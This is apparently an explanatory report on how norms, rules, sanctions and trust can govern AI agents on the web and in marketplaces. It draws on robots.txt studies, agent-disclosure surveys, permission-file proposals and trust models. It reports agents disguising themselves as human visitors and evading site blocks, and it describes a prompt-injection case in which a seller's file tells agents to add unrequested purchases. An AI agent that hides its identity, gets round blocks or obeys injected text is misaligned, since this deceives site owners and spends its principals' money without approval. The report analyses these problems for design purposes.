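Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled test, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They analysed 40 days of traffic to 36 of Duke University's websites, including visits from 130 bots that gave a recognisable name. For the main experiment, they changed the robots.txt file on one busy site every two weeks.

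The first version, the baseline, closed only a few minor pages. The second added a 30-second delay. The third closed everything except one directory to most bots, and the fourth closed the entire site to them. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines, at the university's request.

The researchers then measured what share of each bot's behaviour followed the rules. For the delay, this was the share of pauses that lasted at least 30 seconds; for the directory rule, the share of requests for permitted pages; and for the full ban, the share of requests for robots.txt, the only file a bot was allowed to fetch. The table gives the average shares, weighted by traffic, for six of the nine categories of bot. SEO crawlers collect data that helps site owners rank higher in search results, and headless browsers run without a visible window, often to copy pages.

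| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEO crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All nine types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The averages support this, but they may give the wrong impression of what the file accomplishes. Many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before being asked to, and a bot that came only once automatically counted as compliant. The study also tested just under thirty bots individually. The delay rule significantly raised compliance for only six of them, while the directory rule and the full ban each did so for twelve. Each of the stricter rules therefore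 changed more bots' behaviour than the delay rule did, even though overall compliance with them was lower. Some of the bots that improved significantly still fell far short of full compliance.

The category figures can also be misleading. Those for AI assistants are identical to the figures for a single bot, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User. Of the five search engine crawlers the study lists individually, four complied almost completely with the full ban, and the fifth, Yandex, scored 36%. All five scored above the category's average of 19%, so very active crawlers outside that list must have pulled it down.

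A company's promise to respect robots.txt did not reliably predict whether its bot would. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot, whose owners make that promise, followed both bans completely. Applebot scored only 4% under the full ban, although Apple makes the same promise. Bytespider, whose owner ByteDance makes no such promise, scored 3%.

Some bots could not have responded to a new rule because they never fetched the file containing it. This was true of 9 of 34 bots in the delay test and 15 of 47 in each of the other two tests. On three other university sites, where the file stayed the same, fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week. An owner who tightens the rules may therefore wait a long time for any effect.

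Impostors account for some of the violations. For 18 bot names, a small share of traffic came from unexpected networks, which suggests that others were using the names. Only 33 of the 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name across all 36 sites came from such networks, though the university's filters may have stopped other impostors earlier.

The experiment with changing rules ran on a single site, all 36 sites belong to one university, and the results cover only bots that gave a name. Named bots made up about 42% of the recorded sessions, and the rest came from people and an unknown number of bots that did not identify themselves. The study also left out any bot that made fewer than five visits under one of the versions of the rules, so it may have missed some of the most obedient bots, such as any that read the ban once and left.

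In autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues tested programs that fetch a page because a user has asked a question. Only Anthropic's program visibly requested robots.txt from their test sites. They saw no such request from ChatGPT-User, and could not have recognised one from xAI's program, which identifies itself as an ordinary browser. Their file allowed everything, so the test does not show whether Anthropic's program would have obeyed a ban, although a program that does not read the file cannot follow it. In the Duke experiment, early in 2025, ChatGPT-User had fetched only robots.txt during the full ban. OpenAI now states that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each request, so its practice has probably changed.

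In the same tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs usually made one request per question, while xAI's made a median of six, often at the same time. When the server replied that it was temporarily unavailable and specified a ten-second wait, none of the programs waited and then tried again. Anthropic's gave up, which put no further load on the server, whereas OpenAI's retried too early.

### Whether agents disclose what they are

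Both of Eichmann's lists begin with identity, and the other rules depend on it to some extent, because a server's owner cannot complain to an agent's operator without knowing who that is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined what developers had published by the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents. For 21 of the agents, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

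Technical identification was also inconsistent across agents. Seven agents had a stable name and a published range of network addresses, which let websites check who was visiting. Six used names similar to Chrome's and home or local network addresses, which made them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Developers of six agents stated that their crawlers respect robots.txt, while 16 agents had no clear statement about robots.txt, tests for human visitors or methods of access. One product, Browser Use, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

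Staufer and colleagues relied on documents and did not test the agents, so some agents may disclose more than their developers have written down. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries but sent substantive comments for only 4 of the 30 agents.

Eichmann thought others should be able to trace a personal agent to its user, but even the better-behaved agents don't allow this. The name ChatGPT-User identifies OpenAI, not the clinic. That is probably enough for most purposes, since OpenAI can deal with a complaint. It also lets the clinic avoid telling every seller what it is shopping for.

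Agents have a reason to hide if honest identification gets them blocked, and their hiding gives sites a reason to keep blocking. Eichmann already expected that people would use agents that imitate human visitors to avoid detection. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable terms of access, recounts an August 2025 report by Cloudflare that Perplexity used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents by default from pages that display ads on new domains.

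### Clicking, buying and logging in

The seller's robots.txt file has no group for the clinic's agent, so the rules under the asterisk apply. The agent may read the product pages but must stay out of /basket/, so it cannot buy anything if it takes the file literally. The seller probably wanted to keep crawlers from filling baskets, not to turn away a paying customer. But robots.txt only lets an owner allow or disallow addresses for named bots. The owner cannot use it to let an agent view a form but not submit it, log in only with a customer's consent, or order only after a person has approved the payment.

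Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a second file for such rules, agent-permissions.json. It has a section for precise rules about parts of a page. Each rule consists of an action, the part of the page it concerns, whether the owner allows it, and any conditions. The seller might write:

```
{
  "verb": "submit_form",
  "selector": "#order",
  "allowed": true,
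  "modifiers": {
    "human_in_the_loop": true
  }
}
```

One condition would let an agent submit the order form once a person has confirmed. Another can limit how often the agent acts, for example to ten clicks on a button per hour.

Another section of the file gives guidelines in ordinary language for conduct that doesn't correspond to a single button. A site owner could ask agents to add "_bot" to their usernames when they open accounts, or not to send users direct messages. The file can also point agents to a programming interface, which is usually more reliable for both the agent and the site than clicking through pages.

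The precise rules are more dependable than the guidelines because software that controls the agent's browser can check them before each click and block a forbidden one, regardless of the language model's output. The guidelines are added to the text the model reads, and it may misread or ignore them. Marro and colleagues have written software that checks the rules for agents and a tool that helps site owners create the file.

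However, the checks run on the agent's side, so a website still has to trust the agent. The seller cannot tell from the file whether a person at the clinic confirmed the order. The proposal deliberately omits enforcement because small sites could not afford it. Its supporters hope that developers will comply to avoid being blocked, so that sites can concentrate on agents that break the rules. They suspect that many agents would follow such rules if given the chance, but they offer no measurements. They also concede that the file suits shops and booking services better than sites funded by advertising, which lose money even when an agent follows every rule.

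The guidelines create a new risk of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. A dishonest seller could write that agents must add a yearly service contract to every order. Marro and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat the file as untrusted, even though the agent is supposed to obey it. One sensible approach would be for the agent to accept the seller's restrictions readily, but check anything that adds to the task against the clinic's instructions.

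A rival proposal, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), presents a file called agents.txt as more than an honour system, because servers would automatically apply its rules according to the purpose each agent declares. That works only if something verifies the declaration. For example, the sample file includes a rule that refuses entry to "malicious-bot", but a malicious agent is unlikely to identify itself by that name.

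The IETF is working on the narrower problem of how a site owner can state what others may do with content after obtaining it. It set up a working group in January 2025 and hoped to finish that year. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the group asked for final comments in September and got a response it had not expected. It then moved its target to August 2026. By an IETF meeting in March 2026, the group had removed many of the contentious terms.

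The 19 August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) contains only two categories of use. An owner can write "train-ai=n, search=y" to object to the training of generative models but allow search. If two statements about the same content conflict, the more restrictive one applies unless the conflict can be settled another way. The group has no consensus on even these two categories. In early October, Lumar, a website-scanning company, rated the scheme's adoption as "Specification only".

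The clinic's agent fits neither category. It is not training a model when it reads a product page, and "search" covers applications that direct people to the original page, not those that summarise it. The scheme concerns the use of content, so it does not cover placing an order. Keller and Thomson also state that preferences are "not a security mechanism" and let the recipient decide whether to follow them.

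## How norms bind agents, and what enforces them

The clinic's agent might expect a seller's server to answer within two seconds and the seller to deliver a part the clinic has paid for. Only the second expectation is a norm, because if the part never arrives, the seller is at fault and the clinic can respond by demanding its money back or warning other buyers. If the server takes five seconds, the agent's estimate was wrong and the agent should adjust it.

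A norm can bind a program that does not understand it. The programmer may have built the norm in, so that breaking it is never one of the program's options. Or the program may have no record of the norm, but the firm that runs it loses money after each breach and eventually changes the code. A request in robots.txt becomes a norm only once crawler operators generally accept that they should follow it and somebody objects when they don't.

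### Obligations and commitments

An obligation is something an agent must do, a prohibition is something it must not do, and a permission is something it may do. Logicians call these deontic terms. The clinic might oblige its agent to report every purchase, prohibit it from spending more than 400 euros, and permit it to choose among the three sellers.

In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) propose storing norms of this kind as data that language-model agents can check. Each record names two agents, a condition and a required result. In one example, a testing agent must check code for privacy leaks once a coding agent has written it.

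Many norms between buyers and sellers arise from promises. A seller that wants to sell a part has a goal, which it can drop without wronging anyone, but once it accepts an order it has a commitment. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019) argue that a commitment carries normative force because it concerns what one agent would bring about for another.

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment by four things: a debtor, who owes something; a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it; a condition that the debtor must bring about; and a context group, whose norms apply and which settles disputes. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, left the group aside and added a second condition, which has to hold before the debt falls due. In that form, the seller's side of the clinic's order is:

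```
C(seller, clinic,
  clinic has paid 300 euros,
  seller delivers a sound part within seven days)
```

The seller need not deliver anything until the clinic pays. Once the clinic pays, the seller owes the part unconditionally, and the commitment ends when a sound part arrives. If a commitment has several conditions, they can be removed one at a time as each is met. Singh's example is a pharmacy that promises medicine to a customer who pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer has shown the prescription, payment is the only remaining condition.

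The wording of a commitment matters because Singh wanted conditions to depend on facts in the world unless they explicitly mention somebody's state of mind. Committing to make the sky green is different from committing to make it look green to the creditor. The seller could promise a part that works, which may require an independent test, or a part that the clinic accepts as working, which lets the clinic reject a sound part.

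The 2008 paper also distinguishes promises from claims. If a seller says "This part is sound" and the part is worn, the claim was false when the seller made it. "You will receive a sound part" is a promise, which a seller who has sent a worn part can still keep by sending a sound one in time.

Singh's earlier paper lists six things that can happen to a commitment:

| Operation | In the clinic's purchase |
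|---|---|
| Create | The seller accepts the order |
| Discharge | A sound part arrives |
| Cancel | The seller withdraws, on whatever terms the marketplace sets |
| Release | The clinic finds a spare in its stockroom and lets the seller off |
| Delegate | A wholesaler takes over the seller's duty to deliver |
| Assign | The clinic transfers its claim to the part to another clinic |

"Delegate" here means passing an obligation to another agent, not granting authority. Singh considers the option to cancel important, and criticised traditional computer science for treating commitments as irrevocable. Agents need some freedom to change course, but commitments would be meaningless if agents could cancel them at will. Singh can also express a general "ought" as a commitment that a member owes to the whole group and cannot cancel, although the group can release the member from it.

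Writing a commitment down makes it clear who has broken it, but does not make anyone keep it. The exchange may not even start. Suppose the seller commits to deliver if the clinic pays, and the clinic commits to pay if the seller delivers. Both could wait forever without breaking either commitment. Singh notes that such pairs of commitments are common in business.

### Rules fixed at design time

Designers can sometimes avoid such problems by agreeing on rules before any agent runs. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies this approach with mobile robots. If one programmer controls all the robots, they must foresee every interaction and may have to reprogram everything when a robot joins. If the robots have no common rules, they may have to negotiate at every step or constantly appeal to a central controller. A social law, such as keeping to the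 right of a path, prevents head-on collisions without constant negotiation or appeals to a controller.

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out two traffic laws for robots on a square grid. The first, for robots that cannot sense one another, requires them all to keep moving along a single winding loop that passes through every square. The robots don't collide, because they all move one square at a time in the same order. But on a ten-by-ten grid, a robot that needs to go back one square has to make 99 moves.

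The second law is for robots that can detect others one square away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. Further rules govern movement inside the blocks. This law also prevents collisions, but it lets the robots plan routes close to the shortest.

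A good law has to rule out harmful combinations of actions while leaving every agent a way to reach its goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also identified restricted versions of the problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

The guarantee against collisions holds only if every programmer obeys the law. With traffic, this is a fairly safe assumption, since a robot that drives on the left when everyone else keeps right is likely to damage itself. But the clinic's seller saves money by sending a bad part. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory had assumed obedience, and that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. Social laws therefore work well for things like message formats and the order of steps in a sale,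 where everyone benefits from doing the same thing, but they do not ensure that a seller will be honest.

### Rules that the platform makes unbreakable

If designers cannot count on agents to obey norms, a platform can try to make disobedience impossible. An electronic institution is a platform that defines and enforces which roles agents can take, which messages they can send and in what order. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) described general-purpose software for running such institutions. In such systems, an intermediary program sits between each agent and the others and passes on only the messages the rules allow.

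A marketplace could use this to apply hard security to the steps of a transaction, rejecting any offer from an unregistered seller or any order above 400 euros from the clinic's agent. The forbidden message would have no effect, even if an agent were dishonest or a language model had misread its instructions.

Fasli (2007), in *On agent technology for e-commerce*, uses an auction house to show the limits of this approach. The house can block bids from unregistered agents and check that a credit card is valid before accepting a payment. But it cannot easily make the winner pay, so if the winner doesn't, the house has to keep its deposit and bar it from later auctions. The house also cannot stop bidders from agreeing outside the auction to keep prices low, because it never sees those conversations. It can only choose auction rules that make such agreements less attractive.

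The platform also cannot check the quality of the pump part. It can confirm that the seller sent a message stating "part dispatched", but not what was in the box. Vague norms are hard to enforce too. A platform cannot block unfair treatment of small clinics until somebody decides which prices or delays count as unfair, and sellers may find ways around that definition.

Unbreakable rules also block reasonable exceptions. If the marketplace requires seven days' notice for a cancellation, the clinic cannot cancel on the day it learns that the manufacturer has recalled the part, even if the seller would agree. Designers can add exceptions, but only for cases they have thought of.

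### Rules that agents can break at a price

The remaining option is to let agents break a rule and penalize them afterwards. To see how large the penalty has to be, suppose a seller owes the clinic a new part that costs 200 euros to supply. It could save 150 euros by sending a worn part that looks the same and costs 50. In three cases out of ten, the worn part fails before the deadline for complaints, and the marketplace then fines the seller.

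Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the probability of detection and *s* the sanction. The seller keeps *g* in every case and loses *s* with probability *p*, so on average cheating brings in *g* − *ps*. This is no better than honesty if

*p* × *s* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *s* ≥ *g*/*p*.

With a gain of 150 euros and a detection rate of 0.3, the fine has to be at least 150/0.3 = 500 euros. At exactly 500, cheating and honesty pay the same on average, so a marketplace would want to set the fine somewhat higher. A fine equal to the gain would leave the cheat with an average profit of 105 euros per sale.

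If the seller must also return the 150 euros when caught, the additional fine can fall to 350, because the total loss is still 500. Better detection also lowers the fine needed. At a detection rate of 0.6, a fine of 250 is enough, whereas a rate of 0.1 requires 1,500. Paying for inspections may therefore be a practical alternative to very large fines.

Large fines are a problem if the marketplace sometimes punishes honest sellers. Suppose one sound part in twenty breaks because the clinic installs it badly, and the seller gets the blame. An honest seller now pays an average of 0.05 × *s* per sale in fines, so deterrence depends on the difference between the rates at which cheating and honest sellers are fined. The fine must be at least 150/(0.3 − 0.05) = 600 euros. At that fine, an honest seller loses an average of 30 euros per sale, out of a profit of 100.

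The marketplace must also be able to collect the fines it imposes. If it holds a deposit of 200 euros and cannot reach the seller's other money, it can collect at most 200 euros, and it would have to catch at least 75% of cheats. The threat of exclusion adds to the sanction only as far as the seller values future sales, and adds little if a seller with a bad reputation can return under another name.

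Like the earlier calculation about repeat orders, the formula works only if somebody responds to incentives. Fines matter to a software agent's principal rather than to the agent itself, and the principal can replace the agent or change its instructions. The formula also gives a sanction no deterrent value if nobody ever detects the conduct it punishes.

### Agents with explicit principles

Detection and punishment are especially difficult on a space probe far from Earth. With such missions in mind, *Philosophical Agents* (Rose and Huhns, 2001) proposes giving agents explicit ethical principles. The design has seven layers. The lowest reacts to immediate events. The next five, in ascending order, cover theorem proving or utility maximisation; beliefs, desires and intentions; decision theory; social commitments; and the norms and conventions of the agent's society. The top layer contains philosophical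 principles, which let the agent consider the long-term effects of its behaviour on that society.

For a space mission, Rose and Huhns adapted Asimov's laws of robotics into seven principles. Each one gives way to those above it:

1. Do not harm the mission, through action or inaction.
2. Do not harm other participants in the mission.
3. Do not harm yourself.
4. Make rational progress towards the mission's goals.
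5. Follow established conventions.
6. Make rational progress towards your own goals.
7. Operate efficiently.

Rose and Huhns want laws and ways to punish offenders alongside their proposal, which is meant to guide agents when nobody is watching or when no specific rule covers the situation. For example, they describe research on a team of helicopter-flying agents that can keep working together after the leader crashes because another agent takes over. If the agents have no time to vote on a new leader, they can follow a convention that the most senior one takes charge.

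Rose and Huhns think that explicit principles would also give people a reason to trust agents. Engineers can prove that small, well-specified systems are correct, but they can't do this for large networked systems, where errors and surprises are inevitable. As agents become more complex, their users understand less about how they work. A user who knows an agent's principles could predict roughly what it will do without following every calculation. If the user also agrees with those principles, it seems reasonable to let the agent act alone.

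These principles are attractive, but they do not always tell an agent what to do. Rose and Huhns themselves point out that Kant's categorical imperative, one of their models for right action, gives no way to resolve conflicts between duties. They also want agents to keep promises, help others and repay kindness, but do not rank these duties. An agent on a probe might therefore find it acceptable to monopolise the link to ground control because it values its own task. Rose and Huhns describe the ethical theories they draw on as "of justification, not of deliberation", meaning that an agent can use them to defend a choice but not to arrive at one.

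The ranked list handles conflicts better, but Rose and Huhns overstate what it can do. They write that deadlocks, in which agents wait for one another indefinitely, would disappear because they violate the sixth principle. But the clinic and the seller, who each promised to act after the other, could both follow the list and keep waiting. Paying first could harm the clinic, delivering first could harm the seller, and the third principle, against harming oneself, outranks the sixth.

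The pump purchase also lacks the shared mission that the first, second and fourth principles depend on. All the agents on a probe serve the same expedition, but the clinic wants a cheap part that works, the seller wants a profit, and they have no common goal that could override both. A marketplace might supply a substitute, such as "do not harm the marketplace", but the seller's owner would have to agree to put it before profit.

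Even good principles are of limited use to a stranger who cannot check them. The clinic can read a statement of principles on the seller's website, but a dishonest seller can copy it. Even an honest statement may not describe what the agent does, because a language model can misinterpret or fail to follow written principles, just as it can with a website's guidelines. The argument for trust is therefore strongest for an agent's developers, who can inspect and test the agent, and weakest for someone encountering it for the first time.

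In *An Agent Architecture for Long-Term Robustness*, Rose, Huhns and colleagues (2002) began testing the approach in a simulation. Groups of 6, 12 or 24 agents collected mineral samples on a grid for 100 steps. Self-interested agents did as well as cooperative ones when the samples were scattered at random. Cooperation helped when the samples were clustered, because an agent that found a cluster could tell the others. This suggests that the value of a principle such as helping others depends on the task. The results provide little evidence about trust between strangers, since all the agents in a run had the same design. Rose and colleagues recognised that malfunctioning or malicious agents could spread false information, and went on to study its effects on agents that believed everything others told them.

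Dam and colleagues have more recently proposed a way to bring agents' conduct closer to the stated norms. A separate component would check an agent's goals, then its plans and finally its actions. For example, it would discard a plan to write a secret access key into a program, and remove users' network addresses that the agent had accidentally logged. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the agent, but they still have to implement the norm checks between agents and test whether these help. If the component worked, it would make a developer's claims about an agent more credible, but the clinic would still have to trust the seller that it was switched on.

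### Conventions that nobody designed

Agents can also develop common rules without a designer or platform to impose them or fines to enforce them. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow because they expect the others to, even though another pattern would have worked as well. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of language-model agents would develop a convention.

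In the main experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs. Each picked a letter from a list of ten, shown in a different order each time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five encounters, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group or rewarded it for agreement across the group.

All the groups eventually settled on a single letter. Groups using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the fifteenth round, while those using the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of as many as 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters. When Llama 3.1 agents had only two letters to choose from, simple reactions were enough to spread one letter through the group. An agent whose first choice had matched its partner's repeated it 99.4% of the time, and one whose choice had failed switched 97.3% of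 the time.

The groups favoured certain letters even when individual agents did not. With a choice between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked each about half the time, yet groups tended to settle on M. The imbalance appeared by the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this accumulated as agents met others who already tended to choose M. Testing the agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not have revealed the preference.

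Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. The share required varied with the model and the letter. It was 2% in one Llama 3 experiment, or a single agent in a population of 48, and 67% in a Llama 2 experiment. Llama 3.1 groups that had settled on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. An earlier experiment with people supported a threshold of about 25%.

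Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might just be repeating what they had learned in training. When questioned, a model's answers identified the setup as a coordination game and gave the standard advice to repeat a successful choice. They also thought it trivial that an agent would pick a letter again after a match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the questioned models had answered as if there were only one opponent. If every pair had stuck rigidly to its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. The standard advice also would not explain why a group abandons a letter that works.

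The reply makes it unlikely that the groups were repeating a known outcome. The models may still have acquired their general tendency to coordinate from training, and Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that the influence of prior knowledge is hard to test conclusively. For someone running a marketplace, the tendency's effect may matter more than its origin.

It is hard to know how far the results apply to real markets, because the models date from 2024 or earlier, every agent in a group used the same model, and partners met at random. Agents also lost nothing by adopting one letter instead of another. A single stubborn agent might have much less influence if the new convention cost the others money.

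The experiments do show why agreement is no evidence of quality. The agents earned points for choosing the same letter, whichever it was, so the groups could not have discovered that one was better. A market could settle on a convention in the same way, even when the choice matters. Suppose most sellers' agents come to expect full payment before the buyer can inspect a part. A clinic's agent that asks to inspect first gets confused replies or no offers, so it stops asking, which strengthens the convention. The convention leaves buyers with all the risk, but it is stable because any agent that departs from it alone does worse.

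A convention can also be bad for everyone who follows it. If agents settle on a way of naming parts that omits the pump's model year, sellers will send wrong parts and buyers will return them. Including the year would help both sides, but other agents may not understand the first one to do it. A marketplace could then announce a better rule for everyone at once, as Shoham and Tennenholtz's designers do.

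## Trust between agents

Norms, fines and conventions can make a seller more likely to send a sound part, but none of them guarantees it. The clinic's agent still has to decide whether to send 300 euros to a stranger. Researchers mostly agree that its trust should depend on what it expects the seller to do, but they disagree about what that expectation consists of and whether a single number can represent it.

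### Trust as a probability

The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that another agent will perform a certain action. According to Chandrasekharan (2002), most of the literature accepts this definition. The person who trusts must form this estimate before they can check on the action, and the action must affect what they do themselves. The clinic meets both conditions, since it pays before it can test the part and will order only if it thinks the seller is likely enough to deliver. The probability is subjective because two clinics with different experience could reasonably give different figures for the same seller.

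Gambetta also thought that the probability people need before they trust someone varies with their circumstances. A soldier who walks about in view of the enemy during an unofficial truce has to be almost certain that nobody will shoot, because a mistake would be much worse than staying in the trench.

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, expressed trust in formulas that a program could use. Marsh distinguished three kinds of trust: an agent's basic trust, which is its overall readiness to trust others; its general trust in a particular agent; and its situational trust in that agent for a particular task. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane.

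Each kind of trust has a value from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because someone who trusts blindly has stopped thinking about the other agent, which he did not count as trust. A value of zero differs from distrust and may mean only that the two agents have never met.

To find its situational trust, an agent multiplies three numbers:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

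Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much the task matters to it at the moment. The general trust in this formula is an estimate from similar past dealings. Marsh's optimists use the highest value they remember, pessimists the lowest, and realists the average. The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above this threshold:

threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

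Suppose the clinic's agent rates the utility of the part at 0.8, its importance at 0.5 and its general trust in a seller at 0.6. Multiplying these gives a situational trust of 0.24. If the agent puts the risk at 0.3 and the seller's competence at 0.7, the threshold is about 0.12, so it buys because its situational trust is above the threshold.

The formulas can also produce absurd results. Suppose the agent distrusts another seller, with a trust value of −0.5, rates its competence at only 0.2 and puts the risk at 0.5. The situational trust is now −0.2. Competence and trust add up to a negative number, which makes the threshold about −0.83. Since −0.2 is above that threshold, under the rule the agent should buy from a seller it considers both unreliable and incompetent. Marsh noticed this problem himself, called such results nonsensical, and suggested that later versions might leave trust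 out of the threshold.

As long as importance is above zero, it cannot affect the decision, because it multiplies both the situational trust and the threshold and so cancels out. Marsh also gave a second version for urgent tasks, in which greater importance does make cooperation more likely.

It is also unclear what the numbers mean. Marsh described them as subjective probabilities, but a probability cannot be negative. He expected others to revise the formulas and preferred to be "obviously wrong rather than imprecise". That seems a fair defence, since a vaguer account would have hidden these problems.

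### Trust as a set of beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that describing trust only as a probability leaves out the reasons behind it. In their account, an agent can trust another only if it has a goal, such as getting a pump to work again. It must believe that the other agent is competent, for example that a parts seller can supply a part that fits. It must also believe that the other agent is willing, which includes sticking to its intention if a better offer comes along. And it must believe that it depends on the other agent, or at least does better by relying on it than not.

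These beliefs can be stronger or weaker, and Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate a degree of trust from them:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity covers outside circumstances, such as whether a courier can reach the clinic. Suppose circumstances are perfect for two sellers. The clinic's agent rates one, an expert with a mixed record of honesty, at 0.95 for ability and 0.7 for willingness. It rates the other, an honest beginner, at 0.7 for ability and 0.95 for willingness. Both come out at 0.665, but the clinic should treat them differently. The threat of a bad review might make the expert behave better, but it would not help the beginner, who needs the pump's exact model number and perhaps someone to check the part.

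Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, and often they are not. Suppose a seller has good stock half the time and willingly sends sound parts then, but the rest of the time has only worn parts and tries to pass them off as sound. Ability and willingness are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but the true chance of receiving a sound part is 0.5.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue partly against the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that the word "trust" added nothing to the analysis of commerce beyond a calculation of risk. They concede that Williamson would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. To show that it is more than that, they imagine an anxious father whose daughter is going out with a boy from his son's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not for the probability that the boy will attack her. He would not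 care about the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that contains only the probability cannot explain why some facts should change that probability and others should not.

This is a good argument against reducing trust to a number, but it doesn't rule out using one. The clinic's agent eventually has to decide whether to buy, and Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that a probability derived from the beliefs can guide that decision. They would also set a limit on acceptable damage. If a bad part could injure a patient, the clinic might refuse any unfamiliar seller, however good the odds.

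### Trustworthiness, reliance, confidence and control

Trust is an agent's attitude toward another agent it depends on, while trustworthiness is a quality of that other agent. An honest seller that opened yesterday may be trustworthy even though no one trusts it yet, and buyers may trust a skilled fraudster.

In 2000, Munindar Singh distinguished three kinds of trustworthiness. Someone may be trustworthy because they are ethical and hold themselves to a higher standard than their contracts require. They may look out for the interests of the people they work with, for example by cancelling an order as soon as they no longer need it instead of letting it lapse. Failing both, they may simply be rational, so that others can predict their actions and influence them by rewarding good conduct.

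An ethical seller might replace a part that breaks the day after the warranty ends. A supportive one might tell the clinic that a cheaper part would be enough. A merely rational seller would do neither unless it expected to benefit, but it might still send a sound part to protect future sales. The clinic can check a rational seller's trustworthiness most easily, because it can work out the seller's incentives without knowing its character.

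Singh also required competence and honesty, and thought honesty meant more than making true statements. A grocery store might recommend its most profitable milk over the brand the customer prefers. Everything it says about the milk could be true, but the customer would have little reason to trust its next recommendation.

Reliance is the act of depending on someone, with or without trust. If a clinic needs a pump working tonight and only one seller has the part, the clinic may rely on that seller without trusting it. The clinic may also trust a seller but never rely on it, because it never orders anything.

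Chandrasekharan follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in distinguishing confidence from trust, which involves considering alternatives. Someone who leaves home without a gun because carrying one never occurred to them is confident that they will not need it. If they consider the chance of needing it and decide to leave it behind, they are showing trust. The clinic's agent probably has confidence in the network that carries its messages, but it needs trust to choose a seller.

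Control is what the clinic does to influence or limit the result, such as inspecting the part, signing a contract or demanding a deposit.

### When the clinic should buy

A sound part leaves the clinic 200 euros better off and a bad one leaves it 300 euros worse off. If *p* is the chance of a sound part, the clinic gains on average when

200 × *p* − 300 × (1 − *p*) > 0

This simplifies to 500*p* > 300, so the agent should buy only if *p* is above 0.6, which is also the break-even point for a buyer who chooses sellers at random.

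The sociologist James Coleman's classic model also makes the decision to trust depend on the expected gain and loss. A formula that Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) take from Snijders and Keren covers cases where the alternative to trusting is worth something too:

threshold = (*S* − *B*) ÷ (*G* − *B*)

*G* is the result if the other party behaves well, *B* the result if they behave badly, and *S* the result of not trusting them. For the clinic, *G* is 200, *B* is −300 and *S* is zero, which again gives 0.6. But suppose the manufacturer sells a guaranteed part for 380 euros. The clinic could then gain 120 euros without risk, so *S* is 120, and the threshold for buying from a stranger rises to 420/500, or 0.84. A seller who hasn't changed may therefore be worth trusting one day and not the next.

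The rule assumes that the clinic cares only about the average result. A clinic that could not afford to lose 300 euros would want better odds. The rule also requires a value for *p*, which a reputation system is meant to supply.

A seller can exploit the rule by changing what the buyer thinks is at stake. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how people who recruit others into network marketing tell stories that make selling to friends and family seem like a benefit instead of a drawback. Joining then looks rational to the recruit, even though the business hasn't changed. A seller's agent could similarly tell the clinic's agent that the part will save thousands of euros in repairs. If the clinic's agent believed this and raised *G* to 2,700 euros, its threshold would fall to 0.1. The clinic should therefore set the part's value itself and not let its agent take the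 figure from a seller.

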